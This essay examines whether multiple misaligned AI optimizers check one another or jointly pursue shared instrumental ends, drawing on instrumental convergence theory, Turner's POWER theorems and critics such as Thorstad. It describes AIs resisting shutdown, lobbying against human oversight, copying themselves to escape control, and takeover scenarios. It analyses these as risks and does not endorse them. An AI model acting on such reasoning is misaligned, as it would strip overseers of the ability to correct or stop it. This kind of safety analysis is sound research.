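# Whether Rival AI Optimizers Cancel Out or Push the World Toward Shared Instrumental Ends

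## Two views of a world with many powerful AIs

Several companies and countries are building advanced AI systems, and writers on AI risk disagree about whether that makes people safer. Some expect rival AIs to hold one another in check. Others expect the rivalry to do little to protect people, because AIs with opposed goals would still need many of the same things.

Suppose one AI system runs a firm to maximize output of product A, while a second runs a competing firm to maximize output of product B. A ton of steel that goes into A can't go into B, so the two systems are opponents. Yet both run on chips and electricity, and both can make more of their product with more power plants, land and machines. Neither will make much of its product if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal. The two systems lobby against each other when the local council decides which firm gets the output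 of a new power plant. But they lobby on the same side, without needing to contact each other, when the council decides whether to build the plant at all or whether officials may shut down an AI that runs a factory.

The residents can take comfort that each system gains by exposing the other's bribes, and that neither can take over the town without first beating its rival. But they also have reason for alarm, because both systems are capable and oppose them on how much land goes to industry and who can turn the machines off.

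### The terms of the dispute

Both systems are AI optimizers, meaning they steer the world toward outcomes that rank high by some goal. A system that pursues A clumsily still counts as an optimizer. Saying that an optimizer "wants" something describes where its choices tend and implies nothing about feelings.

A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental end is what it wants because it helps with other goals. For the system that makes A, product A is the final goal and electricity is an instrumental end. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagined odder final goals, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating digits of pi forever. He held that even a very intelligent agent could have such goals, since more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. His example of an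 instrumental end was filling out a tax return. Hardly anyone has an urge to do it, but people do it because the trouble that would follow otherwise would interfere with most other things they care about.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals share many instrumental ends. The maker of A and the maker of B both want power plants, and the sand counter and the pi calculator would want them too, to run their computers. Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain ends because reaching them raises an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. He allowed for exceptions, noting that an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own.

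Autonomy, one of the instrumental ends at issue, means an AI's freedom from human correction, shutdown or oversight. An AI is misaligned when its final goals differ from those of the humans concerned. The owners of the first firm may want profit, a clean river and a long life for their children, while their system, without any malice toward them, steers only toward more A. Its goal also differs from its competitor's, so the two AIs are at odds with each other as well as with the people around them.

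A unipolar world has one dominant AI, while a multipolar world has several powerful AIs, none of them dominant. The world stays multipolar while each system can still thwart the others, but it would become unipolar if the maker of A bought up, hacked or wrecked every competitor. Many writers call the dominant AI a singleton, which AI Safety Book's *What is an AI singleton?* defines as an AI that gains decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and humans. LessWrong's reference page *Multipolar Scenarios* refers readers to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, the blogger Beren (2026) separates multipolar worlds with an oligopoly of a few AIs, which game theory can describe, from those with a population so large that economics and evolutionary theory describe it better.

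Which of these worlds arrives depends a good deal on the leader's head start. Beren argues that a self-improving AI will leave the field behind only if it can double its capability in much less time than its lead over its nearest competitor. If training a successor takes three to six months, a leader in a close race gets through few rounds of improvement before the others start theirs. Beren therefore leans weakly against the very fast self-improvement that older scenarios of a single AI assumed.

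### Rivals as a check on one another

The hope that AIs will police each other goes back at least to the roboticist Hans Moravec. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children*, a blog post that shares its title with his 1988 book, says its writer knows of no earlier or more influential statement of the idea than his. Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed the idea in December 2015, when they announced OpenAI, then a new research organisation. *Should AI Be Open*, a Future of Life Institute essay written against the plan, quotes Musk telling the journalist Steven Levy that there were two schools of thought, one for many AIs and one for a small number, and that "probably many is good". In remarks reprinted by Elektor, Altman reasoned that most humans are good and together contain the few who are not, and he thought a great many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way.

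Altman's argument works only if most of the AIs, or most of the people directing them, are good. The science fiction author David Brin tried to avoid that assumption in his July 2023 WIRED article *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. He argued that the only thing that has ever restrained powerful people is competition with other powerful people under rules, as when one lawyer faces another in court. Soon, he wrote, only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs that cheat, so people should "sic them on each other".

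Brin proposes that each advanced AI be a distinct individual, roughly as strong as its competitors, with a registered identity anchored in a particular piece of hardware that anyone could query. People, institutions and friendly AIs would refuse to do business with an AI that failed the check. An AI that exposed a peer's misconduct would earn a reward, perhaps more memory, processing power or access to physical resources. Brin hopes this would keep working after human regulators have fallen behind, because the AIs doing the monitoring would grow more capable along with the AIs they monitor.

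This claim concerns only one kind of multipolar world, though, and Brin was scornful of others. In a blog post that month, *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) rejected AIs that serve as corporate slaves and AIs that spread like an invasive blob, along with the single all-controlling machine. Brin (2026) suggested that AIs might maintain the system he favored because they could look at an apparently empty universe and conclude that civilizations which concentrate power tend to stagnate and die out. That is a guess about what very capable minds would find persuasive, and Brin does not claim to know that the scheme would work.

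Albert Wenger, a venture investor, assumes even less. In *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025), he allows that all the superintelligent AIs might be misaligned, but argues that fear would restrain them, as in nuclear deterrence. An AI that tried to dominate would have to expect the others to attack it, so the prudent course would be to "stay dark", holding enough resources to pursue its own project but too few to draw attention. If he is right, the maker of A would want power plants, as any optimizer would, but would build only a modest number to avoid provoking an attack from the maker of B.

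Beren also argues that when no single AI decides everything, people can make a mistake with one system and do better with the next. Beren gives the example of GPT-4, which researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align on their first attempt without having seen it or its precursors. A few years of trial and error with earlier systems produced methods that worked reasonably well. A multipolar world also makes the race less desperate, since a developer who arrives a few months late loses little besides market share.

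### Opposed ends, shared means

The pessimistic view begins with a claim about individual AIs. In *The Basic AI Drives*, posted in 2007 and published in a conference volume in February 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued against the idea that an AI with a harmless goal will be harmless. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

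In a 2012 paper, Bostrom turned this into a general thesis. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for it by still existing then, and by still having the same goal. Greater intelligence and better technology help with most projects. Resources help because, with mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose. Even an AI with a modest goal could keep acquiring resources. One that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then test the count repeatedly, using more resources as long as it valued each further check more than what it had to give up. Bostrom spelled out the implication for people in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." His 2014 book brought the thesis to a wider public. That July, the philosopher John Danaher explained it for readers of the Institute for Ethics and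 Emerging Technologies as a reason to think superintelligent AIs slightly more predictable than their unlimited choice of goals would suggest. Researchers have since examined the thesis with formal models.

If two such machines share a valley, one making A and the other B, and Bostrom's reasons apply to both, each has grounds to press for more generating capacity and less human power to interfere. The machines would disagree about how to divide the power plants, but both would oppose residents who want fewer plants. Replacing one misaligned AI with two, or two hundred, changes who wins the contracts but may still leave the fields covered in concrete.

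Wenger concedes that a group of AIs might gang up on humanity, which would leave people worse off again. But the pessimist's argument does not require AIs to cooperate, because each has its own conflict with the people who might shut it down. Salib and Goldstein (2026), writing in the *Virginia Law Review*, model that conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, although both would be better off at peace. Under present law, they argue, humans and AIs would each do best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. They propose to change those incentives by giving AIs certain legal rights.

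The pessimistic view is weakest where it moves from one AI to several, a difficulty Bostrom himself acknowledged. He made his most dramatic prediction, unlimited expansion into space, for a singleton, which by definition has no serious rivals. Where other superintelligences may exist, he wrote, strategy complicates an agent's instrumental reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend", and the complications might seriously qualify his examples. For instance, a latecomer may find nothing left to acquire. Wenger's argument is about the case Bostrom left open. A rival can give the maker of A a reason to stay small, or a reason to seize the power plant today because the maker of B will have it tomorrow. Instrumental convergence alone doesn't determine which reason is stronger.

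### "Safer than one" and "safe"

People who argue about multipolar worlds often confuse the question of whether many misaligned AIs are safer than one with the question of whether they are safe. Safe here means that people keep their lives, their livelihoods and some control over what happens next.

Being safer than a misaligned singleton is fairly easy. In Beren's description of a world with a singleton, humanity gets one attempt at alignment, and if it fails, the best available outcome is extinction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a misaligned singleton would permanently end human control in 95 cases out of 100, and a group of misaligned rivals would do so in 70. The rivals would clearly be safer, and anyone forced to choose should choose them, but humans would still lose control in most cases.

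Even the claim that a multipolar world is safer is open to dispute. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post connected with the Foresight Institute, compares the dangers of both worlds. Those of a multipolar world include the spread of tools for biological and cyber attack, a constant risk that some AI will attempt a takeover, and traps in which parties acting in their own interest produce a result they all dislike. The dangers of a single centre of power include permanent lock-in of the wrong values, corruption, and pre-emptive war by those about to lose. The post tentatively concludes that the multipolar world may be "the lesser evil", but this conclusion only ranks the two worlds and doesn't establish how dangerous the multipolar one would be.

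In the town, rivalry can make the residents safer without making them safe. If the maker of B reports every bribe that the maker of A pays, the residents are better off than they would be under A's maker alone, so that part of Brin's case holds. But a rival has reason to report conduct that hurts itself. If a change in the law would free both systems from the threat of shutdown, neither gains by denouncing the other for seeking it. An optimist who claims the residents are safe has to explain what restrains the AIs where their interests agree. Wenger offers an answer for resources, since a visible hoard alarms every competitor. It is harder to see why one AI's escape from human oversight would alarm another, unless the escape also made it a more dangerous rival.

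People also confuse the question by comparing a world of many AIs with the wrong alternative. Many who prefer a single AI imagine an aligned one, while many who prefer several imagine that a single AI would be misaligned. The choice has to be made before anyone knows which it would be. Let *p* be the probability that a single dominant AI would turn out aligned, and *q* the probability that people would fare well among many AIs. If those are the only two outcomes that matter, many AIs are the better bet whenever *q* is greater than *p*. If *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.2, Musk is right that many AIs are better, but choosing them still leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

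A multipolar world need not consist only of misaligned AIs. *AI Safety in the Presence of Multiple ASI Systems*, a July 2025 post from Pointers Gone Wild, considers a case in which nine laboratories build safe systems and a tenth does not. Altman's 2015 reasoning fits this case well. Beren thinks the result depends on whether attack is easier than defence. If it is much easier, a single rogue AI can do immense damage and perhaps take over. If the two are about even, the other nine can contain the rogue and eventually shut it down, much as societies live with some criminals. Societies can do this because most of their members do not share the criminals' aims, but there would be no such majority among ten misaligned AIs that all sought the same power plants.

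## When opposing efforts cancel and when they add

Two numbers can describe each AI's effect on the town. The first is its effect on how the two firms divide the available steel and electricity, positive if product A gets more and negative if product B does. The second is its effect on how many power plants the town builds. Agent A, which makes product A, has the effect (+3, +2), and agent B, which makes product B, has the effect (−3, +2). The sum is (0, +4). Their effects on the division of supplies cancel, but the town has four extra power plants, twice as many as either AI would have added alone.

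A fiercer dispute would not change this sum. If the AIs pushed by (+30, +2) and (−30, +2), the result would still be (0, +4). A resident could not predict the number of plants by watching the AIs fight in court.

The model assumes that both AIs push for plants. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to that assumption because the fact that power would help an agent reach a goal doesn't show that the agent will pursue it. Agents have several goals and aren't always willing to sacrifice the others for one. If agent B also cared about the river and didn't want new plants beside it, its pair would be (−3, 0) and the town would get two extra plants instead of four.

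*Policy Tug-O-War*, by the economist Robin Hanson, describes politics in similar terms. It says that policies can vary along thousands or millions of dimensions, but most debate concerns a few, such as the overall tax rate, where each side pulls against the other. Hanson advises people who want to improve policy to pull the rope sideways, since few will bother to resist. This also works for an AI whose aims are bad for the town. While the council argues about which firm deserves the electricity, both AIs can pull toward more plants and meet little resistance.

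*Pulling the Rope Sideways* reports that some people who had been arguing about Hanson's metaphor bought a rope and tried it. Pulling sideways had about the same effect as pulling in one of the usual directions. The test was quick and the post gives no measurements, but the result isn't surprising, because two teams pulling against each other keep the rope taut, and a taut rope is hard to bend. Rivals can hold things in place in the same way, for instance when two firms sue each other over the only good site for a power plant and neither can build there.

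Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, pointed out that any two-player game with money payoffs splits in exactly one way into a zero-sum game, in which one player gains what the other loses, and a team game, in which both receive the same amount. The team part of any outcome is the average of the two payoffs, and the zero-sum part is half the difference between them.

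In their example, two hot-dog vendors in a beach town choose each day between the airport, with 80 customers, and the beach, with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. If the first goes to the beach and the second to the airport, they earn $600 and $80. The team part is $340 each, and the first vendor earns $260 more than that while the second earns $260 less. If both go to the beach, they earn $300 and $100, and the team part falls to $200 each.

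Both will go to the beach, however, because each vendor earns more there whatever the other does. Together they make $400 when they could have made $680, so their separate choices work against their common interest. In the same way, a common interest isn't enough to make the efforts of the town's two AIs add. They add only if each AI, acting for itself, gains by pushing in the shared direction.

### What has to hold before efforts add

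To cancel or add, the efforts must also change the same physical quantity. If agent A wants copper and agent B wants fresh water, both are seeking resources, but the sum of a ton of copper and a ton of water isn't a quantity that matters to the residents. The two efforts may still draw on the same inputs, since mines and pumps both need land and electricity.

Two rival AIs' efforts may not block each other. Companies face a similar situation when supplies are short. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports on the World Energy Outlook 2026 from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which found that shortages of memory chips, advanced chip packaging and power equipment are limiting the data-center industry's growth. While factories can't make more memory chips, an extra order from one company mostly takes chips from its competitors. But a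 long queue of orders also gives chipmakers a reason to build another factory, so orders that cancel out this year may add to each other over five years.

Finally, outsiders may not resist strongly enough to stop the shared push. If the residents push by (0, −1), the town still gets three extra plants, and if they push by (0, −4), it gets none. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* describes opposition from communities worried about electricity prices, although the IEA says the evidence so far shows no consistent link between data centers and higher prices. Physical limits can also hold back the push. In Denmark, Finland, Texas and Northern Virginia, the planned data centers would need far more power than the grids can now supply, and the IEA doesn't expect companies to build all of them.

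### Total and share

Rivals can all help raise the total number of power plants, even while they compete for shares of the output. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) reports an IEA forecast that world electricity use will rise from 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 30,700 in 2027, and every country could use more over that period. The IEA also tracks 93 large AI data centers, whose combined capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts to about 17 in two years, according to TechRadar. Many of the companies behind such sites compete directly, and this hasn't kept the total down. People run these firms to serve paying customers, so the figures show that rivalry and growth can occur together, but not what misaligned AIs would want.

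Shares must sum to 100%, so if both AIs double their electricity use, each keeps the same share. Rank is stricter, since only one AI can be the town's largest electricity user, however much they all consume.

Rival AIs' efforts don't necessarily cancel out when the supply of a resource is fixed, because both AIs can gain at a third party's expense. Suppose a valley has 100 fields, of which its residents hold 60 and two rival AIs hold 20 each. Both AIs could expand to 40 fields, leaving the residents with 20.

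Abram Demski's *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* explains that contestants for a fixed supply don't necessarily want opposite things, even though people often call such contests "zero-sum." In game theory, payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent how much each player prefers each outcome. A game is completely adversarial only if every outcome that is better for one player is worse for another. An election is zero-sum in political power because the number of seats is fixed, but its results can still be better or worse for everyone. Demski adds that any two-player game fits inside a three-player zero-sum game. The two AIs and the residents could be in such a game, with both AIs gaining at the residents' expense.

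Demski also warns against adding utilities without extra assumptions. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by 100 changes the sum of the two players' payoffs, even though that player's preferences, and hence the game, stay the same. So the sum (0, +4) makes sense as a count of plants, which have a common unit, but not as a measure of the two AIs' combined satisfaction.

Resources, influence and autonomy differ in how easily rivals can all gain them at once. Given time to build, every rival's efforts can add to the total supply of a resource like electricity. The amount of land is fixed, so rivals can all gain land only from someone outside the rivalry.

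Whether one agent's influence reduces another's depends on the issue. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines a group ordering pizza in which everyone is so deferential that they would accept any topping anyone proposed. Each person then has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has less because the others have it too. But if people want different toppings and refuse to give way, one person can get the pizza they want only if the others can't prevent it. The town's AIs are in this kind of conflict when the council decides which firm gets the electricity. When the council decides whether to build the plant, the AIs want the same outcome, so a gain in influence for either helps both.

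Efforts to gain autonomy may add most easily of all, because freedom from oversight is not a limited resource. If agent B escapes human control, agent A doesn't become any easier to shut down. One change in the law could free both. Even if the AIs escape separately, for example by copying themselves to computers their owners don't know about, each escape adds to the number of AIs that people can no longer correct.

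This holds better for general rules than for particular cases. An uncontrolled agent B is a more dangerous competitor, so agent A might want officials to control B tightly while it tries to loosen their control over itself. The ideal law for A would bind only B. If each AI can get officials to act against the other, their efforts to gain autonomy partly cancel too. Tarsney also gives a reason to expect AIs to seek power of any kind less strongly. In a complex multipolar world, where nobody can hope for near-absolute power and seeking power is risky, we may be able to predict fairly little about what AIs will do from the usefulness of power. An AI that does well enough under supervision might not try to change the law.

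### How much the fighting would have to cost

So far, fighting has taken no effort away from building. Suppose instead that each AI spends effort on the fight that would otherwise have produced *c* power plants. Each then adds 2 − *c* plants, and together they add 4 − 2*c*. The total reaches zero only when *c* is 2, which means that each AI puts all its building effort into the fight. If *c* is one half, the town still gets three plants.

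More rivals could change this if every AI has to fight every other. Suppose each AI builds half a plant less for every opponent it has. Two AIs then give the town three extra plants, and so do three, because the third AI's building only makes up for the extra fighting. Four AIs add two plants. Five add none, because each AI loses all of its building effort to fighting its four opponents. An AI that fought only its closest competitor would still add plants, no matter how many others there were.

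Sabotage can cancel the shared push with less effort. Suppose each AI diverts *x* of its two units of effort from building to wrecking, and each unit of wrecking destroys *k* of the other's plants. Each AI then has a net gain of 2 − *x* − *kx* plants, which is zero when *x* is 2/(1 + *k*). If wrecking a plant takes as much effort as building one, *k* is 1 and the AIs must spend half their effort on sabotage to cancel the growth. If one unit of effort can wreck three plants, they need to spend only a quarter of their effort on sabotage.

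Fighting between the AIs also makes it easier for residents to resist. If residents block three of the AIs' four extra plants, one remains, and a fight that reduces each AI's total by half a plant eliminates it. The fighting here only has to offset what residents can't stop by themselves.

But fighting that sets the AIs back doesn't always help the residents. A server that attacks a competitor's network uses as much electricity as one that designs better products, and a firm that builds walls around its factory still uses steel and land. If the residents worry about how much land and power the machines consume, rather than how much of A and B they make, much of the fighting adds to the problem. Only fighting that destroys machines or keeps the AIs from building them reduces that consumption.

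### Counting optimization in bits

Adding up pushes requires knowing how hard each AI pushes, but sometimes an observer sees only the result. For that case there is a measure in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best and a way of counting them. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that happened, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take minus the logarithm to base 2:

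optimization power in bits = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives a small example. If someone achieves the second best of eight outcomes, a quarter of the outcomes are at least that good, and minus the base-2 logarithm of a quarter is 2 bits. Each extra bit halves the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good. A one-in-a-million result comes to 19.9 bits.

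The town's possible outcomes form a grid. There are 32 ways to divide the supplies, numbered from 1 (best for product B) to 32 (best for product A), and 32 levels of resource use. That makes 1,024 outcomes, which for now count equally. Suppose the AIs struggle for years and the town ends up with division 17, about the middle, and the top level of resource use.

If we rank the outcomes by how well A does in the division, positions 17 to 32 are at least as good for A as the actual result. That is half of all outcomes, so the result scores 1 bit. By B's ranking of the division, it scores slightly lower, about 0.9 bits. These figures suggest that the AIs cancelled out.

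When the same outcomes are ranked by resource use, however, only the 32 at the top level do as well as the actual one. That is one in 32 of all the outcomes, or 5 bits. By this ranking, the town looks as if a single strong optimizer had steered it.

Each AI ultimately wants to make its own product, and it makes more if it has a larger share of a larger total. Suppose agent A ranks outcomes by its position multiplied by the resource level, which gives this result a score of 17 × 32, or 544. Of the 1,024 outcomes, 153 score at least that high, so the result is worth about 2.7 bits to A. The same calculation for B, counting positions from the other end, gives about 2.6 bits. The contest between them was a draw, yet each did better by its own final goal than it would have in most random outcomes. For residents who want as little industry as possible, the result scores 0 bits, since every outcome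 on the grid is at least as good.

We can't say whether opposing efforts cancel until someone names a ranking of outcomes. But if the ranking is chosen after the event, any outcome can look optimized. Thirty coin flips produce some particular string of heads and tails, and under a ranking that puts that exact string first, the result is worth 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore adds the condition that a claim about what a mind wants and how powerful it is must help predict what happens. The 5 bits for resource use are meaningful if people expected the AIs to increase it, as believers in instrumental convergence do, but much less so if someone picked that measure afterwards because it scored high.

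The count also depends on what would have happened without the AIs. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that it isn't clear what a million random tries would be, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* handles the problem by using default probabilities instead of a plain count. This could matter a lot in the town. If people's own demand for electricity would have brought resource use to the top level in half of all futures, reaching it scores only 1 bit. The same caution applies to the growth in world electricity use. Infobae reports that the IEA's director attributes this growth to electric cars and air conditioners as well as AI data centers.

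Bits don't show which AI was responsible, either, and the measure gives no basis for crediting each AI with 2.5 of the 5 bits. *Optimisation Measures*, a sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, suggests that the optimization in independent events should add up, as information does, but leaves open how to formulate that rule. It also shows that Yudkowsky's measure can give a lower score to an action with a higher expected utility, because the measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, not how much better one is than another.

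Both kinds of arithmetic assume that neither AI responds to the other. In the first sum, agent A pushes for two plants whatever agent B does. But two new plants for A might frighten B into pushing for four, giving the town six. They might also provoke B into attacking the plants or, as Wenger expects, persuade B to stay small. Theorems on rivals' POWER and strategic models of overuse and wasted effort let one agent's gains or choices depend on what the others do.

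## Do agents with different goals want the same means?

The town gets four extra power plants only because the example gives each AI a push of +2 toward building them. The usual reason for expecting real AIs to push that way is instrumental convergence. Bostrom's thesis is that certain ends are useful for many final goals, which he treats as "implying" a second claim, that many agents will pursue those ends.

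The philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes the two claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calling the first Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Likewise, Agent A will lobby for another power plant only if it sees how the plant would help and nothing else it values outweighs the gain.

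Bostrom addressed the first condition by arguing that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize their instrumental reasons. But intelligence doesn't remove an agent's other goals.

### A fork with one option or three

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a proof. They used a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. The agent chooses an action in each state and collects a reward that depends on the state it is in. A reward function assigns a number to every state and represents the agent's final goal. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient.

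Suppose a robot stands at a fork. Going left shuts it down for good, while going right leads to a hall with three rooms, any one of which it can stay in forever. We don't know the robot's goal, so we give every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The reward for shutting down averages 1/2, and the highest reward among the three rooms averages 3/4.

Those two averages are the POWER of the two states. The definition is:

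POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions, of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from s onward if it acted as well as possible. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the current reward, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front converts the total over time into a figure per step. In the shutdown state, for instance, a robot with reward *x* collects *x* at every later step, which adds up to γ*x*/(1 − γ), and the factor turns this back into *x*. POWER therefore measures how well an agent starting from s could do, on average, across a wide range of goals.

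The robot gains POWER by going right, but whether it does so depends on its goal. A patient enough robot cares only about where it ends up, so it will go right whenever one of the three rooms has a higher reward than the shutdown state. The three rooms and the shutdown state are all equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is best for three robots in four.

This doesn't depend on random draws. If we shuffle any four different rewards, say 9, 5, 2 and 1, among the four places, the shutdown state gets the 9 in only six of the 24 arrangements. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future. If the resting places on one branch include a relabeled copy of those on the other, then at least as many shuffles favor the larger branch as favor the smaller, whatever the rewards. This is because swapping the smaller branch's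 rewards with those of its copy turns each arrangement that favors the smaller branch into its own matching arrangement that favors the larger.

Such models usually represent shutdown as one state that the agent can't leave, while an agent that keeps running can reach many others. Turner and colleagues conclude that in many such environments, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Their example is Pac-Man, where staying alive is best under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's real score.

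For the town, the more important step is from avoiding shutdown to collecting resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that step, suggesting that very patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Their model contains a single agent, and POWER needs a different definition once rivals can interfere. They also caution that trained systems rarely act optimally and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AIs will seek power.

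Even a perfect optimizer won't always take the route with more POWER. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one road leads to three possible resting places and a shortcut leads to two of the same three. The road has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but the shortcut is optimal with probability 2/3, because the best place is usually one it reaches. POWER also counts options the agent would never discover. A room behind one of a billion unlabeled buttons is of little use, so Turner and colleagues define a variant that counts only what the agent knows how to do.

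### Short-term, modest and local goals

The chance that going right is best depends heavily on the robot's patience, γ. With random rewards, including one for standing in the hall, that chance is 1/2 + γ/4. It is 75% for a perfectly patient robot (γ = 1) and 62.5% when γ is one half. It is 50% when γ is 0, because the robot then compares only the hall with the shutdown state and ignores the rooms beyond. Bostrom's case for self-preservation has the same limit, since he applied it to goals that extend some way into the future. An AI that cares only about tonight's delivery schedule, for example, gains nothing from a power plant that opens in five years.

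But impatience alone doesn't make an agent stop acquiring resources. Bostrom considered an agent that discounts the future at a constant rate and could launch one more space probe 100 million years from now. Today the agent puts almost no value on what that probe would bring back, but it discounts the resources the launch would use just as heavily. If the launch will be worthwhile then, discounting is no reason to rule it out now.

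Local goals don't guarantee restraint either. Bostrom imagined an AI that cares only about what happens on its home planet but could still use matter from elsewhere to build defenses around the planet, and computers to work out better uses for what is on it. This argument depends on expansion taking few resources, as it might for a singleton with mature technology. Bostrom added that agents without such technology may often find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort.

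An AI with a modest goal is probably most restrained when acquiring resources is difficult or risky. For the AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips, a lawsuit over a building permit or the risk of alarming a rival could easily outweigh the benefit of another recount. The AI that makes A has no such stopping point, because every new plant means more A. Two AIs with open-ended production goals are thus a favorable case for the claim that rivals push the world toward shared instrumental ends.

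### Why critics find the argument too weak

Thorstad's main objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* is about how far agents would go in pursuing their ends. He argues that showing AI threatens humanity's existence requires a claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue some ends so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want to be paid, but far fewer would rob someone for money, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world. Misalignment alone doesn't show that an AI would go that far, since an AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is also misaligned.

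He objects that the theorem doesn't address this claim. Even if AIs bent on taking over would resist shutdown, it doesn't follow that AIs would be bent on taking over. Keeping one's options open needn't involve harming people either. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines instrumental convergence by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He argues that disempowering humans might close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

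Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state at the fork with Dreamland, a network of 300 harmless states that the robot can move among but never leave. In each, it does something like counting sheep. Dreamland now holds 300 of the 303 resting places, so by the same reasoning a patient robot with random rewards would retire there 99% of the time. If that is right, adding a Dreamland would be an easy safety measure. Thorstad leans instead toward the view that a sensible robot would see these states as much the same, so their number is a poor guide to what it would do.

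This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but a weaker objection to the argument about the town. Agent A wants more of product A, and it can't make any by counting sheep. If we know that an AI's goal is to produce as much as possible, we can see why it would want electricity and want to stay on without counting reward functions. The theorem was meant for cases where we know nothing about the goal.

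Developers don't choose an AI's goals by shuffling rewards. Thorstad imagines that he can either help an old woman across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most shuffles of his values would favor a crime, but the extra options wouldn't make him more likely to commit one. He learned his values from experience, and he expects capable AIs to learn theirs from training in a similar way.

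How well training does this is still disputed. Thorstad acknowledges that an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests, but he thinks such mistakes become rarer and smaller as systems learn from more varied data. When he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to infect people with tumors to speed up research. That is some evidence that the model understands what people want. But the model gave up nothing by refusing in a conversation, while the town's AIs would face years of decisions in which more land and power really would serve the goal.

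In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes a similar objection to a later theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, so its training does not constrain its behavior in new situations. Thorstad objects that, on this assumption, someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes has at best an even chance of leaving an unattended albino snake alone.

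Thorstad also considers a proof by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to get when nobody presses it. Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. He argues that a request can change what an agent prefers. It can also give the agent information, because people who urgently want to stop a machine may know that it is about to cause a disaster.

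The dog's obedience is a good model for an AI that cares at least somewhat about what people want. An AI that values only product A instead learns from the request that someone is about to press the button. Thorstad argues that people who believe in the danger must give reasons to expect this indifference to what people want, and that Thornley's theorem doesn't provide them.

### A grain of truth

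Tarsney gives instrumental convergence more credit. He treats a position as the set of lotteries available to an agent there, where each lottery assigns probabilities to the possible final outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first position. Survival roughly fits this description, since an AI that survives could still do nothing, which has much the same effect as having been destroyed. Electricity and money fit it less exactly. They count as power in this sense to the extent that they help an agent whatever its goals are.

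Most choices, however, open some possibilities and close others. Suppose the town's future has four possible outcomes. In position X, an AI can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In position Y, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An AI that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 to it and one worth 0, does better in X, where it can expect a value of 1, than in Y, where it can expect 5/6. An AI that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, does better in Y, where it can expect 1/2, than in X, where it can expect 1/3.

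Tarsney generalizes this example to prove that we can't use a complete ranking of positions by power to predict which of any two a random agent is more likely to choose, unless we know something about how the agent came by its goals. He makes an exception for absolute or nearly absolute power, which would attract almost any agent that had a good chance of getting it. As he noted, a complex multipolar world would offer few such chances.

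The town's AIs may therefore agree on less than the example assumed. Agent A might prefer a large, exposed plant this year, while agent B prefers a small, well-guarded one that will run for decades. We could predict that both would choose more electricity over less if the cost and risk were the same, but councils seldom get proposals that simple.

### What language models do when someone tries to stop them

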